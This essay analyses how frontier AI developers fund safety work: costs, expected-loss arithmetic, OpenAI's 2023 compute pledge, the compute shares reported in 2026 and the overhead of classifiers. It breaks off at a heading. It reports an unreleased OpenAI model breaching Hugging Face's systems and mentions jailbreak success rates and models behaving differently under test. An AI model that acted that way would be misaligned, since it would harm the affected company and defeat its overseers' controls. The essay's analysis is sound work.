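# The financial case for AI safety spending inside frontier developers

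## What a safety proposal costs and who approves it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. Each employs safety teams, whose main job is to test what models can do and how they behave (evaluation), to make them act as their developers and users intend (alignment work), to monitor them, or to build safeguards against misuse. Safety teams share a payroll and compute with the teams that build and sell the models. Compute is the processing capacity used to train, test and run models. The financial case for AI safety spending is the argument for the safety teams' share of these resources, made in terms that an executive or a board can act on: what the work costs, how much harm it prevents, and who would otherwise have paid for that harm.

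A safety team might ask for a block of chips for three months to check whether a model behaves differently under test than in ordinary use, while a product team wants the same chips to serve customers. Leadership, meaning the executives and directors who allocate staff, compute and release dates, has to choose. The product team can say how many paying customers the chips would serve, but the safety team has no comparably clear figure. Spare compute is also limited. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, predicted in June 2026 that the world would not have enough compute to satisfy demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. He also suggested that if the leading models keep improving roughly in step, the lab with the most compute will win. An executive who believes that will see any compute lent to safety research as a competitive disadvantage.

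### Four kinds of cost

A safety team can ask for staff, compute for research, safeguard overhead or delay, and a large proposal may well involve all four.

Staff is easy to price because finance departments know what an engineer costs. Research compute is processing time for experiments and evaluations, and its opportunity cost is the work the next team in the queue would have done with it. OpenAI drew attention to requests for safety compute in 2023 by pledging a share of its compute to safety. In August 2026 the company said it was increasing the compute it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

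Safeguard overhead is the extra compute that a protective measure uses, as a percentage of the compute it protects. A second model that checks everything the first one does, for example, has to run whenever the first one runs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Bass and Ghaffary report in *Sachin Katti* that OpenAI said its computing capacity reached roughly 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and that one gigawatt can power about 750,000 American homes. If monitoring with 20% overhead covered a tenth of that capacity, it would draw 38 megawatts, enough for about 28,500 homes.

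The cost of delay is the profit and competitive position a company loses by postponing training or release. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month OpenAI said that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and reward) for models nearing deployment, and that it was still holding back its largest planned run. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said of the work to bring training runs up to the new requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". So during a delay the company is also paying researchers who cannot proceed with their work.

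Overhead and delay can cost far more than salaries because they grow with the size of the business rather than the size of the safety team. At a hypothetical developer, thirty researchers at a full cost of $1 million each would cost $30 million a year. A safeguard that adds 5% to a $2 billion annual compute bill would cost $100 million a year. Delaying a model by two weeks would also cost $100 million if the model would have earned $50 million a week in profit. A proposal that lists only its headcount may therefore omit most of its cost, though some safeguards, such as a filter on one rare kind of request, may cost almost nothing.

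The delay figure needs more care than the others because a delay can either eliminate profit or only postpone it. If a rival's next release will end the model's selling life on a fixed date, a two-week delay loses two weeks of profit. If every company's schedule slips together, the developer collects roughly the same profit two weeks later, which costs it about 0.4% of the sum at an interest rate of 10% a year. The same pause therefore costs a company much more if it pauses alone. OpenAI makes a version of this argument, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company says that suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, that it had to decide without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, and that common standards would remove the disadvantage for whoever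 takes more precautions. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument, but the arithmetic behind it is sound.

### Expected loss and net value

The benefit of the work is the harm it prevents. The usual measure is expected loss, which is the probability of each harmful event times its cost, added up over all the events.

Expected loss = Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that event i happens within a stated period, usually a year, and Lᵢ is what it would cost. The list of events must not count the same damage twice. The net value of a proposal is then

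Net value = (expected loss without it − expected loss with it) + commercial gain − cost

where the cost is the sum of all four kinds above, and the commercial gain is any extra profit the work brings in, for instance from customers who would not have bought a less reliable model. Suppose a safeguard costs $25 million a year, brings in $5 million of extra profit, and cuts the yearly probability of a $2 billion incident from 3% to 1%:

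- Fall in expected loss: (3% − 1%) × $2 billion = $40 million.
- Net value: $40 million + $5 million − $25 million = $20 million.

A risk counts in the calculation only as far as the proposal reduces the expected loss, so a team that argues only from the size of a danger has not yet made a financial case. The result also depends on the assumed cut of two percentage points, which nobody can observe. It can therefore help to work out how large a cut the safeguard would need to pay for itself. In the example, it would need a cut of one percentage point, which is worth $20 million, with the extra profit covering the rest of the cost. Leadership can usefully debate whether a one-point cut is plausible, even if nobody would defend 3% as the right starting figure.

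The formula also assigns the same value to a 1% chance of losing $2 billion and a certain loss of $20 million. But if losing $2 billion would bankrupt a company, its directors may reasonably pay more than $20 million to avoid that risk.

### Whose loss, and which budget

So far the example has ignored who pays. Company loss is the part of a harm that the developer bears, such as lost customers, repairs, fines and damages. Third-party loss is the part that falls on people outside the company and that the company does not pay for. Suppose the developer would bear $500 million of the $2 billion. The safeguard then reduces company loss by only $10 million, and its net value to the company is $10 million + $5 million − $25 million, or minus $10 million. The safeguard is still worth $20 million when everyone's losses are counted, but the people who would have to approve it have no financial reason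 to do so if they consider only the company's accounts.

This gap is the main reason good safety work can fail an honest financial test. A law paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), adds that managers' incentives probably widen it by favouring short-term revenue growth over long-term safety. It proposes requiring frontier developers to carry insurance for catastrophic risks, so that insurers would insist on minimum precautions. A company may also choose voluntarily to count third-party losses, and Anthropic's directors have room to do so because it is a public benefit corporation.

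Leadership can also set a risk budget alongside the money budget, which proposals compete for on net value. To set it, leadership caps the total probability of a stated harm that it will accept over a period, then divides that total among the company's activities. A release that would exceed its share has to wait for better safeguards, even when waiting costs the company more than it saves in avoided losses. The proposal's author no longer has to put a price on the harm, but somebody still has to estimate its probability.

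Published safety policies tend to set limits of this sort. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers and finds conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Most policies define the limit by what a model can do rather than by a probability, so the limits resemble a risk budget only loosely at best. Microsoft's policy combines a limit with a comparison of benefits and risks. The recommendation to its executives must argue that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, and that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

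### Who approves

Who approves a proposal depends on what the team asks for. A research lead can presumably move a few people or a small block of compute within an existing allocation. Requests for a bigger block go to the executives who control compute. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* that Uday Ruddarraju, who had run infrastructure at xAI, took over the job of securing and building OpenAI's compute capacity in October 2026 from Sachin Katti, who reported to Brockman. Dividing that capacity among teams is a different job, and it is much harder to tell from outside who does it.

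Decisions to delay a release go to more senior people, and the public record of who makes them is better. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR examined, reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards inform decisions by the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Amazon's senior leadership approves the safeguards and decides whether to launch. At Meta, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist, while at Naver, a South Korean developer, the board or its risk management committee decides. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group may review OpenAI's determinations, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The document also concedes that the new safety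 requirements slow releases.

These rules concern releases and safeguards, and a committee that can block a launch may not have the power to hire anyone. It probably still affects budgets. If a model cannot ship without a certain evaluation, the product side has its own reason to want that evaluation staffed. It has no such reason to support open-ended research that no release depends on, so that research is probably harder to fund.

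### What studies of responsible-AI teams found

The closest research on how such requests fare concerns "responsible AI" teams, which work mostly on issues such as fairness, transparency and privacy at a wider range of companies. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. Most said their employers acted only under outside pressure, above all catastrophic press coverage. Eleven of the 26 volunteered for the work on top of their official jobs. Most interviewees said they lacked measures that captured what their work achieved, so some argued instead that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterwards. Others asked in meetings what would happen if investigative journalists found out.

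*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers, at firms with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Product managers held the power, and they were friendly to ethics staff until a recommendation threatened a launch date. One former intern had to prove to a company that "You will lose more money" without a certain restraint on its platform than with it. He never saw anyone produce evidence that concrete. In effect, he had to estimate how much the restraint would reduce the company's losses, and if the estimate failed, the company would by default carry on as before.

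Leadership's attitude seems to matter a good deal. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-management roles for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. Respondents who said their leaders were committed to responsible AI had between 1.9 and 4.4 times higher odds of following any given practice. Inexpensive individual steps such as protecting private data were the most common (47%), while only 14% had done adversarial testing, which means attacking a system to find its faults. Expensive steps, such as audits or holding back a product, needed the organisation's backing. The survey relies on self-reports and shows only an association, and companies with committed leaders may differ in other ways too.

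The newest and broadest source is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 empirical studies. More than 120 of them mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development, and many describe pushback from leadership when it would cost money or delay a launch. The review collects four arguments that practitioners use to persuade their leaders, and each fits a term in the net-value formula. Making the work less laborious cuts the cost. Customer demand raises the commercial gain. Long-term profit and reputation affect both the gain and the company loss, and regulation turns some third-party loss into company loss. None of the four relies on leaders caring about third-party loss for its own sake. This may be why, according to several of the studies, heavy reliance on profit arguments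 tends to produce surface compliance, with companies adopting whatever suits the business.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to frontier developers. Rakova's interviews predate ChatGPT, and Smith's survey respondents worked in manufacturing and retail as well as IT, mostly as users of generative AI. Frontier developers talk openly about catastrophic risk, and at least one has stopped training runs over it, which is more than most of the interviewees could have expected from their employers. Still, some of the patterns seem to apply. OpenAI tightened its rules after a breach, although it says the breach was not the only reason. Ali's interviewees complained that constant reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic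 risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Deng and colleagues also found that startups struggle more than large firms to support such work because they are focused on survival, and many frontier developers are startups with enormous losses.

Better evidence would have to come from the developers, who publish very little about their internal budgeting. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but these documents describe how a company plans to manage risk, and most such efforts remain voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that leaders at most providers voice support for safety but rarely make specific commitments to it. Google DeepMind scored 10% on this criterion, and xAI and G42 each scored 50%. The public has some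 figures for overhead, shares of compute and the lengths of pauses, nearly all from the companies themselves, but it doesn't have the probabilities and losses that leadership assumed or a list of the proposals that leadership rejected. Without that list, outsiders can't tell how high a proposal's net value must be for it to be approved.

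## Asking for a share of compute: OpenAI's 2023 pledge and the shares reported in 2026

A safety team that can't put a monetary value on the benefit of its work can instead ask for a fixed fraction of the company's resources, which doesn't require estimating how likely a catastrophe is or what it would cost. A safety share is the part of a stated total (compute, staff or money) that goes to safety work. OpenAI made the best-known promise of a fixed share in July 2023, and ten months later it dissolved the team that was supposed to benefit.

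### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new research team under Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast amount of compute to help with the rest of the problem. It also planned to train some misaligned models on purpose, to check that its tests would catch them. Both need a lot of chips, so a promise of compute mattered to this team at least as much as a promise of staff. The promise of compute probably helped with hiring too, since the announcement was also a job advertisement. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment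 Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

OpenAI worded the 20% pledge in two ways. Near the top of the announcement, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it wrote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In both versions, the 20% applies to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so chips that it bought later don't count. OpenAI did not explain whether "secured" covered chips on order, or how it would spread the 20% over the four years. News outlets described the base differently. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote of a fifth of "today's" secured computing power. The South China Morning Post wrote of a fifth of the power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future purchases.

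The team itself was no better informed. For Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a source familiar with its work listed several things the promise might have meant: 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. To see how far apart these are, suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and that the company's total then doubled every year. (Both numbers are invented.)

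| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, reserved for all four years | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of one year's computing, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| A fifth of everything OpenAI runs, as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The last row contradicts the words "to date", so OpenAI can't have meant it, though many newspaper readers probably understood the pledge that way. The other three rows fit the wording but differ by a factor of four. They also quickly become a smaller share of the company's compute. By the fourth year OpenAI would be running 800 units, and a team with a steady 5 units would have about 0.6% of the total.

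OpenAI did not name anyone to check the figure and set no consequence for missing it. It also said it expected many teams to contribute to the work, so it could have counted compute used elsewhere in the company towards the 20%.

### What the team received

The half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn said the team never got close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however it was counted. Its chips came out of the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between the quarterly meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute to start new projects, but leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a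 weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held up its more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and never came back to work after Altman returned. Five of the sources said it became harder for the team to get compute after this, while another said it had been hard from the beginning. The sources said Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win an argument about compute. He and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI reassigned what remained of the group of about 25 people.

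The six sources were anonymous, and some had probably lost the arguments they were describing. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, so its reasons for the refusals are missing. Still, all six agreed on the main point, and Leike complained about compute under his own name.

The refusals may also have had less to do with money than with a disagreement about research. When Leike left, Altman and Brockman wrote that they wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, which Kahn took to mean more work on models then in development and less theory about future ones. Altman later told the *New Yorker* that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, which describes a profile based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. If leadership thought the team was working on the wrong problems,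 a general promise to support safety would probably not have gotten it much compute.

OpenAI has a poor defence against the claim that it broke its promise, because it had called the new team its main bet in basic research on the problem, then turned down the team's requests and dissolved it. It could argue that the pledge allowed most of the compute to come in the last year, so a team with 1% or 2% in its first year was on schedule. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still supply the compute through other teams. Because the pledge left room for these arguments, the team had very little to point to when it was asking McGrew for chips.

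### How researchers obtain compute

OpenAI still seems to allocate compute by the procedure that defeated the Superalignment team. In 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project, as researchers do at other large technology companies. The report, which ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, draws on ten current and former employees. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, is one of the people who choose among projects. The notes to *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a Core Memory podcast interview with him, describe a lab of 500 people and the job of ranking about 300 internal projects. A safety proposal presumably goes through the same sort of ranking.

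The employees said that the system favoured work on the large language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers on other subjects often got no compute, or too little to validate their ideas, and the teams behind OpenAI's image and video models felt neglected. Getting too little can be almost as bad as getting nothing. Suppose a team needs 1,000 chips for a month to find out whether a way of catching deceptive behaviour still works on the company's largest model. If it gets 300, it may only get a result for a smaller model, which an executive can then dismiss for that reason.

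A researcher's standing seems to matter as well. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had spent seven years at OpenAI, asked for more compute and staff to study how models could keep learning after training. Leadership refused, and he left in January 2026 after a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. People familiar with the dispute told the *Financial Times* that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach, so commercial pressure may not have been the reason for the refusal. More junior safety researchers can't count on getting the resources they ask for if even a vice president's request can be refused on scientific grounds.

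The *Financial Times* report was not mainly about safety teams. Most safety teams study language models, so a preference for language models wouldn't in itself hurt them. They are at a disadvantage because a better safety test does less for ChatGPT's next release than a better training method does. Frequent budget reviews may also hurt them. A two-year project under a quarterly budget has to pass eight reviews. If it has a 90% chance of passing each one, and the chances are independent, it has a 43% chance of reaching the end. Any long project faces this problem, and the Superalignment team had set itself a four-year deadline, which would mean sixteen quarterly reviews.

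The case for the credits is that they let executives move chips quickly to whatever looks most valuable. Most research ideas fail, so someone has to be able to turn projects down. Chen also rejected the employees' account. He told the *Financial Times* that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves.

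Chen and the employees could both be right. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. So a company can use most of its compute for exploratory work even if nearly all of that work is aimed at building better language models. Chen's reply doesn't show how much of the research was about safety.

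### The shares reported in 2026

By autumn 2026, developers had released two figures for compute, and outsiders had counted staff and publications. Each of these measures something different.

Anthropic published its figure on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers report how they divide their compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This excludes the compute that serves customers, so if research and development took half of Anthropic's total compute that week, this safety work took about 3% of the total. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company calls the estimate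 conservative and considers compute an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. The estimate also covers only one week, and one large training run could change the shares a good deal.

Anthropic also gave a figure of 12%, and press reports disagree about what it measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research and development, which AI systems carry out themselves. Business Today put it under a heading about safety, with wording that makes it look like safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that between 6% and 12% of the company's computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. The EconoTimes version makes the most sense because it reports that Anthropic discussed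 two possible policies, reserving compute for safety and limiting the compute available to AI research agents, and each policy would need one of the two numbers. Anyone who quotes "6% to 12%" for safety is therefore probably doubling the upper figure by mistake.

Chen told *MIT Technology Review* at the end of September that OpenAI had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of the interview. His figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic estimated the total share it uses for safety, while Chen described an increase on top of whatever share OpenAI was already using. He also seems to have meant all of OpenAI's computing resources rather than those for research alone.

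Monitoring alone could account for all of Chen's figure. The new system adds an overhead of about 20% (unrelated to the 20% pledged in 2023), so applying it to work that used between a quarter and a half of OpenAI's compute would take another 5% to 10% of the total, with none of it going to alignment researchers. OpenAI had also just paused training its latest models when Chen gave the interview, so some of the chips may have been free anyway.

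Even so, the 2026 shift could easily be bigger than the 2023 pledge in absolute terms. In the invented example above, OpenAI runs 800 units by the fourth year, so 5% to 10% would be 40 to 80 units a year. The most generous reading that fits the pledge would have given the Superalignment team 20.

The best available count of safety staff comes from outside the companies. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist, whose piece appeared in Mint, asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they had working on safety. When they declined to say, she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to count them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4%.

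The count could be wrong in either direction. Glass.ai included temporary fellows and people who had taken part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults), and it searched among staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff". But it will have missed people who say little about their jobs online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but offered no others. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 attributed to it "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risk, because safety work is embedded across its main teams. That's plausible, but even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the true share would be only about 7%.

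Publications are easier to count than people. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blogger collected 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind, and used a language model to classify each as safety work or not from its title. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. But a title is weak evidence of what a work is about, and the method counts a short blog post the same as a year's research. The blogger also points out that Anthropic's decline might only mean that its product teams had started to publish more. Publication counts measure what companies choose to announce, so they are the weakest guide to spending among these figures.

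### The same spending under different denominators

Because so many bases are in use, a company can truthfully report very different shares for the same spending. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on compute for safety research. Its spending on all research and development compute matches Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which was $5 billion, including about $500 million for final training runs. It also spends $3 billion on compute to serve its customers, and the compute it had secured three years earlier costs $1 billion a year to run.

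| Denominator | Size | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $500 million | 20% |
| Compute secured three years earlier | $1 billion | 10% |
| All research and development compute | $5 billion | 2% |
| All compute, including service to customers | $8 billion | 1.25% |

The spending, and whatever safety it buys, is the same in every row. The top row is the most favorable to the developer and the bottom row the least. The third row is probably the most useful for decisions about research, because it compares safety with the work that competes for the same chips.

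The numerator also depends on what the developer counts as safety work. If it spends $150 million on monitoring and includes that, its share of research and development compute rises from 2% to 5%. The share can also rise because total compute fell. A company that uses 6 of its 100 units of compute on safety, and then pauses training runs that had used 40, can report 10% without running any more safety experiments.

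Denain and Wu warn that their figures measure spending rather than calculations performed, and that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Much safety research consists of experiments, so its share of the calculations may well be a little lower than its share of the spending.

In the best-known proposal for a fixed share, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety. Those budgets include salaries, so the proposal isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6% of compute, but salaries can't account for the difference. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on research compute and $2.5 billion on research staff. A third of the total is $2.5 billion. If safety gets 6% of the compute, or $300 million, the other $2.2 billion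 would have to come from staff spending, which is 88% of the research payroll. No frontier developer is known to devote close to that share of its research staff to safety, and Glass.ai's count suggests that the actual shares are far lower.

### The argument for a fixed share

Suppose the denominator is settled. Is it a good idea to give safety a fixed share at all?

The argument for a fixed share is that credits put a safety team at a disadvantage, because it must justify its compute again at every review. With a fixed share, leadership debates the allocation once. The team can then plan for two years, hire people who need chips, and survive the departure of its most influential member. This argument doesn't require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

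Outsiders can also check, at least roughly, what share of its compute a developer spends on safety, because computing systems can record which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. The probability of a disaster can't be checked this way. Checking would be especially useful if several developers agreed to act together, since each would want to know that the others were keeping to the deal. If they all gave up the same fraction of their compute, none would fall far behind. Anthropic says it would expect its own figures to change if developers coordinated on the pace of progress, and it plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor measures like these.

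It's less clear how well a fixed share survives disagreement about risk. Suppose that each 1% of compute costs a developer $50 million a year. An executive thinks that the first 1% given to safety would cut expected loss by $200 million, and that each further 1% would achieve half as much as the one before:

- The gains are $200 million, $100 million, $50 million, $25 million and so on.
- The third 1% just pays for itself, so the executive would stop at 3%.

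A colleague believes that the losses at stake are four times as large. By her estimate, the first 1% gains $800 million and the fifth just pays for itself, so she would stop at 5%. Despite their fourfold disagreement about the danger, the two could easily settle on 4%. But this depends on how fast the returns fall. If each further 1% achieves 90% as much as the last, the first executive would stop at 14% and the colleague at 27%, and they would be arguing about risk again. Nobody has good measurements of how fast the returns fall, so it is only half true that asking for a share avoids the argument about risk.

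The main objection is that a share measures the resources put into safety work, not how much that work reduces risk. The column in Mint contains two examples of how loosely resources and results can be connected, although the columnist uses them to make a different point. One person wrote most of the 84-page constitution that guides how Anthropic's Claude models behave. At Google DeepMind, a core team of roughly a dozen people, about 0.3% of a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding research that led to a Nobel Prize.

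A company's safety share can also fall because its safety work has become more efficient. If engineers cut the overhead of a monitoring system from 20% to 10% and it catches just as much, the company is as safe as before but its safety share is lower. A manager with a quota to fill would have a reason to keep the wasteful version, and also to relabel borderline work, of which there is a lot. A test of how well a model writes code could count as a safety evaluation or a product test, and teaching a model to refuse fewer harmless requests could count as alignment or customer service. The more a company embeds its safety work in other teams, as Anthropic says it does, the more of these choices it has to make.

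The objection is a good one, but it applies to most research budgets. OpenAI doesn't know which of its 300 projects will succeed either, and it still has to decide how many chips to give them. Companies in many industries set research budgets as a percentage of revenue for much the same reason. The objection is a strong reason not to score developers by their share, as if one with 10% were twice as safe as one with 5%. It is much weaker when the share is a minimum that leadership can't go below without explaining why. Above that minimum, each proposal can still compete on its own net value.

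A floor only works if the company writes it more carefully than OpenAI wrote its pledge. For example, the company could require that at least 8% of the chip-hours used for research and development each quarter go to safety projects that a board committee has approved, on the same mix of chips that other researchers get. Monitoring the company's own systems wouldn't count. The safety team could carry unused hours forward for two quarters, so it would have no reason to waste them on pointless experiments. Leadership would have to give the committee written reasons before going below 8%.

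This specifies the base, the period and the type of work, and it names someone who will notice a shortfall. It also ties the compute to a list of projects rather than to one team, because teams can disappear quickly, as Superalignment did and as OpenAI's preparedness team reportedly did in 2026. The drawback is that if the safety projects are poor in a given quarter, good product research is delayed while chips sit idle or run experiments that nobody needed.

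The 8% is invented, and a real company would need a way to choose its share. It could copy a competitor's share or pick a round number that sounds serious, as OpenAI may have done with 20%. To justify the share better, it would have to estimate how much harm the extra compute would prevent, which requires the estimates of risk that the fixed share was supposed to let it avoid.

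## The running cost of safeguards: classifiers and agent monitoring

Leadership doesn't need an estimate of catastrophic risk to work out what a safeguard costs to run. The cost mostly follows the compute that the safeguard protects, so a finance department can forecast it like any other operating expense:

Annual cost = (overhead rate × compute bill it applies to) + profit lost from wrongly refused requests + review staff

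The lost profit comes from customers who give up or leave after the safeguard blocks a harmless request. Review staff investigate the safeguard's alarms. It's easy to misapply the formula by multiplying a published overhead rate by the wrong compute bill, as some coverage of OpenAI's monitoring has done.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that check what users ask Claude and what Claude answers, and block exchanges that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The company trains them on examples generated from a set of written rules, the "constitution" in the name. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a prototype that resisted attack well but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, used less compute. In automated tests,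 it cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) from 86% to under 5%. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the overhead from Anthropic's list prices. They counted the tokens (word fragments) in 1,000 real conversations, then compared the price of running them through Claude with the price of running them through the smaller models used as classifiers. List prices include profit, so this works only if Anthropic's margins on the two sizes of model are similar. The average conversation had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so about 97% of what the classifiers checked was input. A product with short questions and long answers would probably have a lower overhead, because writing a token costs more than reading one.

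The average refusal figure amounts to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but the rate varies a lot. On a separate set of harmless chemistry questions, the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4%, about nine times the average rate. A developer with many pharmaceutical customers could lose far more business than it would estimate from the average.

A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared the old design with three new ones:

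| Design | Overhead (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Most of the saving comes from running a cheap classifier on all traffic and the expensive one only on what the cheap one flags. The total cost is the cost of the cheap classifier, plus the share of traffic it flags times the cost of the expensive one. In the third design, the cheap classifier cost a third as much as the expensive one and flagged about 10% of traffic, so the total was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything. The cheap classifier can be oversensitive without annoying users, because its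 alarms lead only to a second check.

The cheap classifier accounted for about 77% of that cost, so the production version replaced it with a probe, a small calculation on numbers that Claude already produces while writing its answer. The probe costs almost nothing and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the expensive classifier, which cuts the total from 0.43 to about 0.055. This agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. An update and better engineering had already made the expensive classifier three times cheaper, so the design change wasn't the only source of savings.

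Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a new overhead of roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The original 23.7% was for a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The same check adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model, so a 1% overhead would be 5% on a model that costs a fifth as much to run. Still, 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%, so most of the fall is probably real. The company also advertises an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The fall is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the old design.

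To see how such figures affect a budget, suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on compute to serve customers and earns $2 billion from them after paying for that compute. Assume also that each wrongly refused request costs the developer the average profit per request, and that review staff cost $5 million.

- At the 2025 rates: $237 million + $7.6 million + $5 million = $249.6 million.
- At the 2026 rates: $10 million + $1 million + $5 million = $16 million.

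Refusals seem cheap here, but by the same calculation the prototype's 44% refusal rate would have cost $880 million. Once a safeguard costs only 1% to run, staff and refusals also make up a large part of the remaining cost.

### OpenAI's 20%

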